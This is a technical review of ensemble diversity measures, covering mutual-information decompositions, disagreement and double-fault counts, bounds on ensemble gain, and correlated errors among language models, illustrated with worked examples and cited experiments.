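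In one of their cases, the partner added information without improving accuracy, because the best decision was always the best classifier's own. They say that such a classifier dominates. Suppose A is right 80% of the time and B 60%. If their errors are independent, together they carry 0.297 bits about the label. If B is also wrong whenever A is, they carry 0.351 bits, so the overlap in their errors adds information. The ideal combiner follows A on every question in both cases and scores 80%. With overlapping errors, though, A is right whenever the two disagree, so the combiner can be certain on that fifth of the questions and 75% confident on the rest.

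### More than two members

Brown extended the identity to any number of members. The extension uses interaction information, which for three variables is the change in what two of them share when we learn the third:

I({X₁, X₂, X₃}) = I(X₁; X₂ | X₃) − I(X₁; X₂)

Larger groups follow the same pattern, and for a group of two it is ordinary mutual information. The information that M members carry about the label is then

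I(X₁, …, X_M; Y) = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y) − Σ I({T}) + Σ I({T} | Y)

where T runs over every group of two or more members. The sums are the ensemble's relevancy, redundancy and conditional redundancy. Diversity therefore exists at every order, as pairs, triples and so on up to the whole ensemble, and measures that compare two members at a time cover only the lowest order. Ten members form 1,013 such groups. Brown describes the high-order terms as intractable to calculate, because they need the joint distribution of many members' predictions.

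The simplest approximation, which keeps only the relevancy and the terms for pairs, can be badly wrong. In both Pairs and One-or-All, any two members are wrong together on 10% of questions, so the pair terms are the same and the approximation gives 0.261 bits for both. The correct totals are 1 bit for Pairs and 0.586 bits for One-or-All. Even two of the three members carry 0.365 bits, more than the approximation gives for all three.

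The approximation also gets worse as the ensemble grows, because the number of pairs rises faster than the number of members. For members that are 80% accurate with independent errors, it gives 0.547 bits for three members, 0.539 for four and −1.52 for ten. The true information can't fall when a member is added, and it can't be negative.

Zhou and Li (2010), in *Multi-information Ensemble Diversity*, found a more compact form. Multi-information is the sum of the members' separate entropies minus the entropy of all their predictions together, so it covers dependence of every order at once. The ensemble's information about the label equals its total relevancy, minus the multi-information, plus the multi-information that remains once we know the label. In bits, this gives

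- Pairs: 0.834 − 0.643 + 0.809 = 1.000
- One-or-All: 0.834 − 0.643 + 0.395 = 0.586

Only the term that uses the label differs. The formula is exact and has few terms, but it requires the joint distribution of all members' predictions, which is hard to estimate for a large ensemble.

Brown applied the pairwise approximation to bagging, which trains each ensemble member on a random resample of the training data, and AdaBoost, which gives more weight to the examples that earlier members got wrong. Both ensembles used decision stumps, which are decision trees with a single split, on a standard breast cancer dataset. As AdaBoost added members, their average relevancy fell, but a drop in redundancy compensated for this. The bagged stumps kept nearly the same relevancy, had very little diversity throughout and had a poor test error.

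The experiment used only one small dataset, and resampling often leaves a stump's single split unchanged, which put bagging at a disadvantage. The label-dependent term, conditional redundancy, stayed constant under AdaBoost and hardly moved under bagging. The difference between the methods therefore came from relevancy and ordinary redundancy, which Meynet and Thiran's score already includes. The experiment is consistent with Brown's expansion but doesn't show that the extra term matters in practice.

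In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Ensemble Diversity* (2010), Brown's student Manuela Zanda tested interaction information further and reported evidence that diversity occurs at several levels of interaction between members. Zanda also used interaction information to build ensembles of augmented naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple probabilistic models. Choosing the models this way took less computation than choosing them by accuracy, and the ensembles were no less accurate.

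### What one more member adds

Someone who builds an ensemble step by step needs to know how much the next member would add to those already chosen. Turkmen and colleagues derive this for yes-or-no questions in their Theorem 4.3. Let S be the members chosen so far, X_S their answers, and Eⱼ an indicator that is 1 when member j is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then

I(Xⱼ; Y | X_S) = I(Xⱼ; Y) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S)

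The new member's value is its relevance, minus the information its answers share with the others' answers, plus the information its errors share with the others' errors. This is the two-member identity with the whole set S in place of X₁, and with errors in place of answers in the last term. Errors can replace answers on a yes-or-no question because, once we know the true answer, we can work out a member's answer from whether it erred, and vice versa. This fails with three or more labels, since two members can both be wrong and still choose different labels.

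The formula also assumes that errors are unrelated to the label. If they are related, the correction I(Eⱼ; Y | E_S) − I(Eⱼ; Y) must be added. Suppose two models answer "yes" to every question, and half the correct answers are "no". Both models are wrong on exactly the "no" questions, so their errors share 1 bit, and the uncorrected formula gives the second model the highest possible value, 1 bit. The correction is −1 bit, which brings the value down to zero, the correct result. Turkmen and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by estimating I(Xⱼ; Y | X_S) directly from labelled data.

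The terms for the third member of each example ensemble, in bits, are:

| | Relevance | Shared answers | Shared errors | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0.278 | 0.365 | 0.722 | 0.635 |
| One-or-All | 0.278 | 0.365 | 0.308 | 0.221 |

The third member adds information to both ensembles, and nearly three times as much to Pairs as to the other. But if we score it only by its relevance minus its overlap with the other members' answers, it gets −0.087 bits in both. A selection rule that only penalizes similar answers can therefore reject a useful member.

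Members can carry less information when they make the same mistakes, even though shared errors have a plus sign. This happens in the two-member ensembles above when both members are wrong on 10% of inputs. Compared with independent errors, the overlap raises the information in shared errors from 0 to 0.087 bits, but it raises the information in shared answers about twice as much, from 0.096 to 0.278 bits.

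### Information lost in combining

In Pairs, the three members' answers determine the true answer exactly. An ideal combiner is always right, choosing the shared answer when the members agree and the minority answer when they don't. With independent errors, its accuracy would be only 89.6%, so correlated errors help the ideal combiner here. They reduce the majority vote's accuracy from 89.6% to 70%, because whenever the members disagree, the two in the majority are wrong.

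Real ensembles are unlikely to err this neatly. A more realistic ensemble has one strong model and two near-copies of a weaker one. Suppose the strong model is right 80% of the time, the other two are right 70% of the time, and all errors are independent. The majority vote and the ideal combiner then both score 82.6%. If the two weaker models are identical, their shared answer is always the majority, so the vote scores 70%, while the ideal combiner follows the strong model and scores 80%. The correlated errors lower the ideal combiner's accuracy by 2.6 points and the majority vote's by 12.6.

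Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning*, call the information that disappears at this step combination loss. It is the uncertainty about the label that remains after we see the ensemble's final answer, minus the uncertainty that remains after we see every member's answer:

combination loss = H(Y | Ŷ) − H(Y | X₁, …, X_M)

where Ŷ is the final answer. The table shows it in bits for three members that are each 80% accurate and vote.

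| Ensemble | Information in the members' answers | Lost in the vote | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the ideal combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1.000 | 0.881 | 70% | 100% |
| One-or-All | 0.586 | 0.055 | 90% | 90% |
| Independent errors | 0.594 | 0.075 | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Identical members | 0.278 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

The members of the Pairs ensemble have the most information about the label, but their vote is the least accurate, so this information doesn't rank ensembles by voting accuracy, even when we calculate it exactly.

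Morishita and colleagues tested the idea on eight language tasks with five types of language model, including BERT and RoBERTa. They generated members in four ways and combined each set in four ways, by voting or with one of three small models that learned to predict the label from the members' answers. This gave 16 ensembles of 15 members each. They calculated a lower bound on each ensemble's error rate from its relevance, redundancy and combination loss. Improvements in this bound had a correlation of 0.984 with improvements in the actual error rate. The correlation was −0.165 without combination loss and −0.238 with the older, looser form of Fano's inequality.

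The comparison is less impressive than it looks. Relevance minus redundancy minus combination loss simplifies algebraically to I(Ŷ; Y), the information in the ensemble's final answer. Morishita and colleagues measured this on the same test sets as the error rate, so a correlation close to 1 is almost guaranteed. The low correlations without combination loss are also partly due to the design of the comparison, because that bound is the same for all four ensembles that share a set of members and so cannot reflect differences in how the members are combined.

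Their results for different combiners are better evidence. The best single model had an error rate of 15.5%. An ensemble of one type of model, trained from different random seeds, reduced this by 9.6% (in relative terms) with a vote and by 10.1% with logistic regression as the combiner. An ensemble of five types of model reduced it by only 6.5% with a vote but by 11.9% with logistic regression, the largest reduction of all 16 ensembles. The five types differed in accuracy. A vote counts them equally, but the regression gave RoBERTa, the most accurate, more than twice the weight of ALBERT, the least accurate. The mixed ensemble had more diverse members than the single-type ensemble, but it had a lower error rate only with a combiner that had learned from true labels.

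### When there are no labels

The obvious objection to using true labels is that they are often unavailable when an ensemble is in use. Wood and colleagues note that Kuncheva calls measures that need them "oracle" measures. Pairwise mutual information and disagreement rates need no labels.

The usual answer is to use labels once, beforehand, so that the ensemble can run without them. Turkmen and colleagues used 80% of their labelled questions to choose models and fit a combiner, and tested the ensemble on the other 20%. If the ensemble combines predictions by their geometric mean, we can also calculate its improvement in log loss over the average member without labels. But we still need labels to calculate the average member's loss, and therefore the ensemble's.

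Label-aware measures also need more data, because estimating conditional redundancy takes a separate table of counts for each class. With K classes, if every combination of labels can occur, the upward bias of the estimate is about K times that of pairwise mutual information. For ten classes and 1,000 inputs, the bias is up to 0.58 bits instead of 0.06. The two biases also have opposite effects, because conditional redundancy counts in an ensemble's favour and redundancy counts against it.

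An ideal combiner needs even more data because it has to learn which label goes with each pattern of answers. Thirteen models answering yes-or-no questions can produce 8,192 patterns. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Turkmen and colleagues had about 8,000 labelled questions to learn them from. The error rate of their chosen ensemble rose from 14.1% with six models to 17.1% with all thirteen, which they attribute largely to patterns that were rare or missing in the labelled data. A majority vote avoids this problem because it doesn't have to learn from labelled data.

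Labels collected beforehand also help only while the members keep making the same kinds of mistake. Unlabelled data can reveal some changes, such as members disagreeing more often. But if an ensemble changed from One-or-All to Pairs after deployment, the accuracy of its vote would fall from 90% to 70% while its members agreed exactly as often as before, so only new labels would reveal the change.

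## The case for counting disagreements and shared errors

Many researchers measure diversity by counting how often two ensemble members give different answers, or how often both are wrong. For yes-or-no questions, this loses very little compared with pairwise mutual information, because some of the counts contain the same information on a different scale. Counts are also easier to estimate, and several of them use the true label simply, by recording whether each member was right.

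### One table, five measures

Suppose members A and B each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Each is right on 80, and on 10 questions both are wrong.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | a = 70 | b = 10 |
| A wrong | c = 10 | d = 10 |

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, give formulas for five measures that need only this table. With the cells written as shares of the inputs (a = 0.7, and b, c and d = 0.1), they are:

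- disagreement rate: D = b + c, here 0.20
- double fault: d, here 0.10
- error correlation: (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)), here 0.375
- Q statistic: (ad − bc) / (ad + bc), here 0.75
- kappa: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), here 0.375

For kappa, two members agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 80% of the questions. Two members with the same 80% accuracy but independent errors would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Error correlation, Q and kappa are all zero for independent errors and positive when members tend to fail on the same inputs. As with pairwise mutual information, an ensemble's score on each measure is the average over its pairs.

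*Diversity of Ensembles for Data Stream Classification* (2019) justifies the double-fault measure on the grounds that detecting simultaneous errors matters more than knowing when both members are right. A vote can only fail if several members fail together.

The next table compares the measures for two members that are each right 80% of the time on balanced yes-or-no questions.

| How the errors fall | Disagreement | Double fault | Error correlation, kappa | Q | Mutual information (bits) |
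|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical members | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both wrong on 10% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.278 |
| Independent errors | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 |
| Never wrong together | 0.40 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.029 |

Every column puts the pairs in the same order, because once accuracy is fixed the disagreement rate determines everything else.

### How the counts relate to mutual information

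If each member says "yes" half the time, their mutual information is 1 − h(a), as before, where a is the share of inputs on which they agree. Since h(a) = h(1 − a), the disagreement rate gives the same result:

I(A; B) = 1 − h(D)

Mutual information falls from 1 bit to zero as the disagreement rate D rises from 0 to 0.5. Two members that are each more than 75% accurate disagree on fewer than half the inputs, so mutual information ranks pairs of such members in exactly the reverse order of disagreement.

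Two ensembles with the same average disagreement can have slightly different average mutual information. If every pair in an ensemble of three disagrees on 20% of inputs, the average mutual information is 0.278 bits. If the pairs instead disagree on 10%, 25% and 25% of inputs, the average disagreement is still 20%, but the average mutual information is 0.303 bits.

Two more formulas hold when both members have the same error rate q:

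double fault = q − D/2

error correlation = 1 − D / (2q(1 − q))

Each member's error rate, q, is the rate of errors it shares, d, plus the rate of errors it makes alone, D/2, which gives the first formula. The covariance of the two error indicators is d − q², and dividing it by their variance, q(1 − q), gives the correlation in the second formula. Kim, who audited such measures on panels of language models, notes that the first formula also holds for members with unequal error rates if q is their average, and that it still holds when averaged over all pairs in an ensemble. For a given average accuracy, raising disagreement by two percentage points therefore lowers double fault by one.

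When there are many classes, mutual information has to be estimated from a large table, which biases the estimate upward. A disagreement rate is a proportion, so it avoids this bias. With 10,000 inputs, its standard error is at most half a percentage point.

Shared errors are harder to estimate because strong members make few of them. If two members are 95% accurate and err independently, we expect one shared error in 400 inputs. A test of 100 inputs will have no shared errors about three times in four, and Q is then −1, its most diverse value, even though the errors are independent.

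### Where they part

If B, like Lee and colleagues' adversary, always contradicts A on balanced yes-or-no questions, the disagreement rate is 100%, the double fault is zero and the error correlation is −1. The pair is then as diverse as possible by the counts, but as similar as possible by mutual information.

Suppose B always gives the opposite of A's answer to a yes-or-no question. Mutual information is then a better guide than a count of disagreements for a combiner that learns from labelled data, because the combiner can reverse B's answers, and the reversed answers only duplicate A's. Neither measure describes a majority vote well. If a third member joins, A and B cancel out on every question, so the vote always matches the third member's answer.

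If two members each name a rare class 5% of the time, independently, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of inputs but share no information. Two members that are 95% accurate on balanced yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, also agree on 90.5% of inputs, but they share 0.547 bits. High agreement may therefore only mean that both members usually give the same common answer.

Kappa on the predicted labels corrects for this. It is zero for the rare-class pair and 0.81 for the balanced pair. Agreement on whether each answer is right or wrong has the same problem, and *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) rejects it as a way to compare vision models with people. Two independent observers with 95% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of images, compared with 60% for two with 71.9% accuracy. Kappa on right and wrong answers is zero in both cases.

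Correcting agreement for chance depends on how we estimate chance agreement. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compares four language-model systems that looked for debt covenants in US companies' annual reports. A change in the rule for document scope brought the share of positive cases closer to one half. Cohen's kappa, the usual chance-corrected measure for labels, then rose for all six pairs of systems, while Gwet's AC1 fell for all six. The changes were small, at most 0.016, but they had opposite signs only because the two formulas estimate chance agreement differently.

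### More than two answers

The two-by-two table treats all wrong answers as the same, so it loses information when there are more than two labels. Suppose two members miss the same 40% of questions but never choose the same wrong answer. Their error correlation is 1, the same as for two identical members. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, criticize kappa computed on right and wrong answers for this reason. Kappa computed on the labels distinguishes between different mistakes, but they argue that it fails to adjust for accuracy.

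If two of an ensemble's five members are right, they win a plurality vote when the three wrong answers all differ and lose when all three match. The double-fault measure is the same in both cases.

Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. It compares how often two models would give the same answer with how often independent models with the same accuracies would. It calculates this expected agreement by assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. Tieman and Markou found that the wrong answers of two different models coincide up to 3.2 times as often as an even spread implies. Their measure instead takes its baseline from the wrong answers that other models give to the same questions.

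Language models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if each picked a wrong option at random. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed.

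In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. When wrong answers are this concentrated, a multiple-choice question is almost a choice between the right answer and one common mistake, so double fault loses little information by ignoring which wrong option each model chose.

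### Comparing ensembles of different accuracy

The measures rank pairs in the same order when accuracy is fixed, but not when it varies. The table compares two three-member ensembles on balanced yes-or-no questions. All errors are independent, and the ensembles differ only in their members' accuracy.

| | Members 80% accurate | Members 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.32 | 0.095 |
| Pairwise mutual information (bits) | 0.096 | 0.547 |
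| Error correlation | 0 | 0 |
| Double fault | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Error rate of the vote | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Relative cut in error from voting | 48% | 85.5% |
| Cut in percentage points | 9.6 | 4.3 |

The 80% ensemble is more diverse by disagreement or mutual information, the two are equal by error correlation, and the 95% ensemble is better by double fault. Voting removes more errors in total from the 80% ensemble, which had more to remove, but a larger share of the errors from the 95% ensemble. Disagreement therefore matches the accuracy gain in percentage points here, and double fault matches the relative gain. The ratio of disagreement to average error, which is 1.6 for the 80% ensemble and 1.9 for the 95% one, also matches the relative gain.

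Error correlation is the only measure of these that isolates whether members fail together more than chance would predict, and it converts into something easy to interpret. An ensemble of M members with an average error correlation of ρ is worth about

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent members. This was how three stock-picking models with a correlation of 0.96 came to equal 1.03 voters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine language models that judged the same items. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would produce less than one such item.

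Kuncheva and Whitaker cite a similar result by Tumer and Ghosh for ensembles that average probabilities. The error above the unavoidable minimum shrinks by the same factor, where ρ is the correlation between errors in the members' probabilities. The derivation assumes that a classifier's errors for different classes are independent, which can't be true because its probabilities must sum to 1.

The number of effective votes is calculated from pairwise error correlations, so it can be the same for ensembles whose votes differ in accuracy. In the ensembles Pairs and One-or-All, every pair of members has an error correlation of 0.375, so the formula gives both 1.71 effective votes. But the majority vote is 70% accurate in Pairs and 90% accurate in One-or-All.

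### Kuncheva and Whitaker's ten measures

Kuncheva and Whitaker tested whether such measures predict how much an ensemble gains. Four of their ten measures (disagreement, double fault, error correlation and Q) are averages over pairs of members, and the other six use the whole ensemble at once.

| Measure | What it calculates | More diverse when |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the votes | Size of the smaller camp, right or wrong, averaged over inputs and scaled to run from 0 to 1 | higher |
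| Kohavi–Wolpert variance | Share of members that are right times share that are wrong, averaged over inputs | higher |
| Interrater agreement | Kappa for the whole ensemble | lower |
| Difficulty | Variance between inputs in the share of members that are right | lower |
| Generalized diversity | 1 minus the ratio of double fault to average error rate | higher |
| Coincident failure diversity | On inputs that at least one member misses, how close the failures are to being solitary | higher |

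The first measure involves no logarithms, despite its name. Some of the others are the same quantity in different forms. For example, Kohavi–Wolpert variance is the average disagreement rate multiplied by (M − 1)/2M.

Their first experiment simulated right-or-wrong records for ensembles of three, five and nine members, with each member about 60% or 70% accurate. Every pair within an ensemble had roughly the same Q, and the ensembles' Q values covered as much of the range from −1 to 1 as possible. Lower Q went with larger gains, and negative Q was better than independence. The ensembles that did worse than their best member all had members that were positively related but not identical, so identical members were not the worst case.

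The second experiment no longer required all pairs to be equally related. It covered all 563 ways three members could each be right on exactly 18 of 30 objects.

The third used real classifiers. Kuncheva and Whitaker took ten measurements from each of 569 breast tissue samples and divided the measurements among three classifiers in every possible 4-4-2 and 4-3-3 split. They tested the resulting 14,700 ensembles on samples not used to train their classifiers.

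The fourth built ensembles of nine classifiers on a speech dataset and an artificial one, using 500 random splits of each. Some ensembles used bagging, and others combined random linear classifiers that only had to do better on the training data than always guessing the same class.

The table gives absolute rank correlations. The last column concerns the majority vote's gain over the best member in the first three experiments and ensemble accuracy in the fourth.

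| Experiment | Between the measures | Between the measures and the gain or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, pairs equally related | 0.95 or more | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| All 563 possible ensembles | 0.94 or more | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| Breast tissue classifiers | 0.26 to 1.00 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| Bagging and random classifiers (averages) | 0.56 to 0.97 | 0.08 to 0.30 |

The measures mostly agree with one another, but their link to accuracy weakens as the ensembles become more realistic. Kuncheva and Whitaker suggest that the result on the breast tissue data was poor because the gains were small, the ensembles had only three members, and both accuracy and dependence varied freely. They add that methods such as AdaBoost, which produce a wider spread of diversity, might show a clearer relationship. To their surprise, the fourth experiment also showed little or no relationship between Q and the members'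 average accuracy.

Mutual information was not among the ten measures, so the study doesn't show that counts work better. But on balanced yes-or-no questions with members above 75% accuracy, mutual information gives the same ranking as disagreement, in reverse. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.33 with the gain in the third experiment, so there is little reason to expect mutual information to do much better on data of that kind.

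### Predicting accuracy is not predicting gain

Double fault looks like an exception to the weak results. Shipp and Kuncheva (2002), in *Relationships between combination methods and measures of diversity in combining classifiers*, built 14,700 ensembles from the breast tissue data in the same way, and another 560 from diabetes data. Only double fault and difficulty correlated more strongly than 0.3 with majority-vote accuracy on both datasets. The correlation for double fault was −0.42 on the breast data and −0.57 on the diabetes data, so ensembles with fewer shared errors tended to be more accurate.

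In Kuncheva and Whitaker's third experiment, however, double fault had a correlation of +0.18 with the vote's gain over the best member. Ensembles with more shared errors tended to gain slightly more, the opposite of what a diversity measure should show. One likely explanation is that double fault largely measures how accurate the members are. Ensembles of weaker members share more errors and have less accurate votes, but their best member is also weaker, so the vote can improve on it more easily.

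For three members, the link with the vote is partly arithmetic. Kim gives an identity that amounts to

error rate of the vote = 3 × double fault − 2 × (share of inputs on which all three are wrong)

Pairs and One-or-All both have a double fault of 0.1, so their votes' error rates differ only because of the last term, which is zero for Pairs and 0.2 for One-or-All. The vote's error rate is always between one and three times the double fault. Shipp and Kuncheva suspected that double fault and difficulty did better because they are not exactly measures of diversity, and they advised calculating the accuracy of the chosen combination method directly.

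Kuncheva and Whitaker recommended Q because it is easy to calculate and equals zero when classifiers are independent. They added that it was not yet clear whether any diversity measure had practical value. According to *When does Diversity Help Generalization in Classification Ensembles?*, later experiments have supported both sides, and no measure has proved superior to the others.

### Why the same diversity gives different votes

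One of the 563 ensembles in the second experiment has members that are each right 60% of the time, with an error correlation of −0.065, slightly better than independence. Its vote is right only 56.7% of the time. Another ensemble that meets the same conditions has the same average disagreement, 0.511, but its vote is right far more often. The table gives the number of objects, out of 30, on which all, two, one or none of the members are right.

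| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuncheva and Whitaker's example | 7 | 10 | 13 | 0 | 17 of 30 (56.7%) |
| Another possible ensemble | 3 | 22 | 1 | 4 | 25 of 30 (83.3%) |

Of the ten measures, only Q and coincident failure diversity differ between these two ensembles. Coincident failure diversity had the strongest correlation with vote accuracy in this experiment, at 0.74.

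Tang, Suganthan and Yao (2006), in *An analysis of diversity measures*, explain why so many measures coincide. They prove that six of them depend only on the members' average accuracy and on one sum of squares. Let lᵢ be the number of members that are wrong on input i, N the number of inputs, M the number of members and P their average accuracy. Then, for example,

double fault = Σ lᵢ² / (N M(M − 1)) − (1 − P) / (M − 1)

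For both ensembles in the table, the sum of squares is 62 and the double fault is 62/180 − 0.4/2 = 0.144. The sum doesn't determine how many inputs most members get wrong. At a fixed average accuracy, the sum is smallest, and diversity greatest, when every input is missed by the same number of members. If that number is less than half of them, the vote is always right. Real ensembles rarely spread their errors this evenly, and spreading them more evenly doesn't guarantee a better vote.

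Tang and colleagues also used these measures to build ensembles. On each of 11 two-class datasets, they trained 300 support vector machines and started with the one that had the lowest training error. They added others one at a time, choosing the machine that made the ensemble most diverse, until they had 150.

Choosing ensemble members by disagreement worked badly. On a heart disease dataset, the ensemble had an error rate of 26.2%, compared with 16.4% for a single machine. Choosing by double fault gave 16.5% there, and it beat disagreement on 10 of the 11 datasets. This is expected because a classifier can most easily disagree with an accurate one by being wrong, while a low double fault requires members to be right where others fail. But the double-fault ensembles beat the single machine on only one dataset and tied it on another.

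Pairwise counts may still help to narrow a search, because a pool of 30 models contains 142,506 possible ensembles of five but only 435 pairs. In preliminary experiments with deep networks, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019, *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*) observed that kappa could help to weed out bad ensembles, which had high values. However, a low kappa did not ensure the best accuracy.

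## The case that low diversity explains the failures

Low diversity can explain why some ensembles gain nothing, even though Kuncheva and Whitaker found that diversity measures can be poor at picking the best of many similar ensembles. Two theorems limit how much an ensemble of similar members can gain, and many studies have found ensembles whose members rarely differ or share most of their mistakes.

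### Disagreement limits the gain

Theisen and colleagues measure both the gain and the diversity of an ensemble relative to its members' average error rate. The ensemble improvement rate (EIR) is the share of the average member's errors that majority voting removes. The disagreement-error ratio (DER) compares how often members disagree with how often they are wrong:

EIR = (average member error − vote error) / average member error

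DER = average disagreement rate / average member error

An EIR of 0 means that the vote matches the average member, and an EIR of 1 means that it makes no errors. The disagreement rate is based on two members drawn at random, and the same member can be drawn twice. With three members this happens a third of the time, so the rate is two thirds of the average over distinct pairs. With a hundred members the difference is negligible.

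Their Theorem 2 bounds the EIR from both sides for K classes:

DER ≥ EIR ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) × DER − (3K − 4)/K

The upper bound, EIR ≤ DER, matters most here and has a short proof. Voting can correct a member only on inputs where that member disagrees with the vote, so it can't reduce the average error rate by more than the rate at which a random member disagrees with the vote. On any input, a random member disagrees with the vote no more often than with a second random draw from the members. If three members split two to one, a random member disagrees with the vote a third of the time and with a second random draw four ninths of the time. The reduction in error rate is therefore at most the disagreement rate, and dividing both by the average error rate gives the bound.

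If the DER is 0.3, voting can remove at most 30% of the average member's errors, however many members there are. The vote's advantage over the best member can't be larger, because the best member is at least as accurate as the average one.

The lower bound holds only for ensembles that meet the competence condition. Let W be the share of members that are wrong on an input. An ensemble is competent if, for every t from 0 to ½,

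P(t ≤ W < ½) ≥ P(½ ≤ W ≤ 1 − t)

We can check this on the three members from the first section, which are 80% accurate and err independently. Exactly one of them is wrong on 38.4% of yes-or-no questions, two on 9.6% and all three on 0.8%. At t = 0, the two sides of the condition are 89.6% and 10.4%. For t above 0 and up to ⅓, they are 38.4% and 9.6%. Beyond that both are zero, so the ensemble is competent.

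Two different members disagree on 32% of questions. The average falls to 21.3% when each member is also paired with itself. Dividing by the 20% error rate gives a DER of 1.07. The vote is wrong on 10.4% of questions, so the EIR is 0.48. With two classes, the theorem only bounds the EIR between 0.07 and 1.07. For eleven such members, the DER is 1.45, the EIR is 0.94 and the lower bound on the EIR is 0.45.

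Pairs and One-or-All both have a DER of 0.67, but the vote's EIR is 0.5 in One-or-All and −0.5 in Pairs. One-or-All is competent. Pairs isn't, because two of its members are wrong together on 30% of questions and no question has exactly one member wrong. A very low DER rules out a large gain, but a moderate DER leaves the gain uncertain. With ten classes, the lower bound on the EIR is positive only when the DER exceeds 1.44, and the DER can't exceed 2.

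For a large ensemble of equally accurate members answering yes-or-no questions, the disagreement-error ratio (DER) equals 2(1 − q)(1 − ρ), where q is each member's error rate and ρ is the correlation between members' errors. If the members are 95% accurate, the DER drops below 1 once that correlation passes 0.47.

### A floor under the error rate

Turkmen and colleagues derive a limit on the error rate itself. They give each model j a hidden score on each question:

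Zⱼ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ

U and ξⱼ are independent standard normal variables. U is common to all the models, and ξⱼ is specific to model j. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold set to match its error rate. For a model that is 80% accurate, the threshold is −0.84, because a standard normal variable falls below that value 20% of the time. This is a Gaussian copula, a standard way to link variables whose individual distributions are known. The parameter ρ is the latent correlation, meaning the correlation between the models' hidden scores. It is larger than the correlation between their errors. At 80% accuracy, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.29.

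Now suppose the ensemble grows without limit. For any given U, the models' individual noise averages out and a fixed share of them is wrong. That share exceeds one half when √ρ U falls below the threshold, and the vote is then wrong too. Its error rate therefore approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − accuracy) / √ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Their Theorem 4.4 establishes this floor even for an ideal combiner. At 80% accuracy and a latent correlation of 0.5, it is Φ(−0.84/0.71) = Φ(−1.19), or 11.7%. Three such models reach 16.1% and nine reach 13.5%. Three models with independent errors would reach 10.4%, so they would beat any number of these.

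| Latent correlation | Floor, members 80% accurate | Floor, members 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 4% |

Turkmen and colleagues estimated latent correlations from how often each pair of language models was wrong together. On medical exam questions, the average correlation among their 12 models was 0.55. It was about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same company and about 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different companies. If members are 80% accurate, the error floor is 17% at a correlation of 0.75 and 10% at 0.45. When the models classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, their accuracies ranged from 91% to 96% and the average correlation was 0.90. At that correlation, even an unlimited ensemble of models with 95% accuracy would remove only about a sixth of the errors. Choosing the ensemble's members well brought modest gains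 on that dataset, as the formula predicts.

The formula assumes equal accuracies and a single shared factor, so it does not apply to an ensemble like Pairs, whose ideal combiner is always right. The single-factor assumption seems reasonable for these models. Turkmen and colleagues simulated errors from the fitted copula, with a separate correlation for each pair of models, and the simulated number of models wrong on the same question closely matched the real data.

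However, U could represent a misconception that models share because they learned from similar text, an ambiguous question, or a wrong answer in the key. All three raise the floor, but only the first means the models are too alike.

### Networks that fit their training data exactly

Theisen and colleagues tested whether ensembles help more when their members disagree more, using eight combinations of model type and dataset. Within each, they varied the members' capacity, such as the width of a neural network or the number of leaves in a decision tree, and compared the disagreement-error ratio (DER) with the ensemble improvement rate (EIR). The correlation was at least 0.96 in six combinations and about 0.8 in the other two, which both used a thyroid dataset.

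These correlations are high partly because of how the quantities are defined. Both have the average member's error rate as their denominator, and the theorem confines one to a range set by the other. The relationship also varied with model type, with random forests and classifiers built on random features giving noticeably different lines on the same data, so a given DER doesn't always imply the same gain.

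The DER does explain a pattern across kinds of ensemble. Theisen and colleagues bagged random-feature classifiers and found that the DER and the EIR both rose with capacity until the members were just interpolating, meaning they made no errors on their training data. Beyond that point both fell, and the DER eventually dropped below 1.

Deep ensembles of five image classifiers behaved similarly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks' width and the number of images per training step varied across the experiments. Every ensemble with a DER below 1 consisted of interpolating networks. Networks sampled by a Bayesian method don't fit the training data exactly, and their ensembles had a DER above 1 and large gains.

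Random forests were an exception. A decision tree stops growing once it fits its training data. Allowing it more capacity after that changes nothing, so the gain from ensembling levels off instead of falling. This could explain why ensembles remain standard for trees while their value for large neural networks is disputed.

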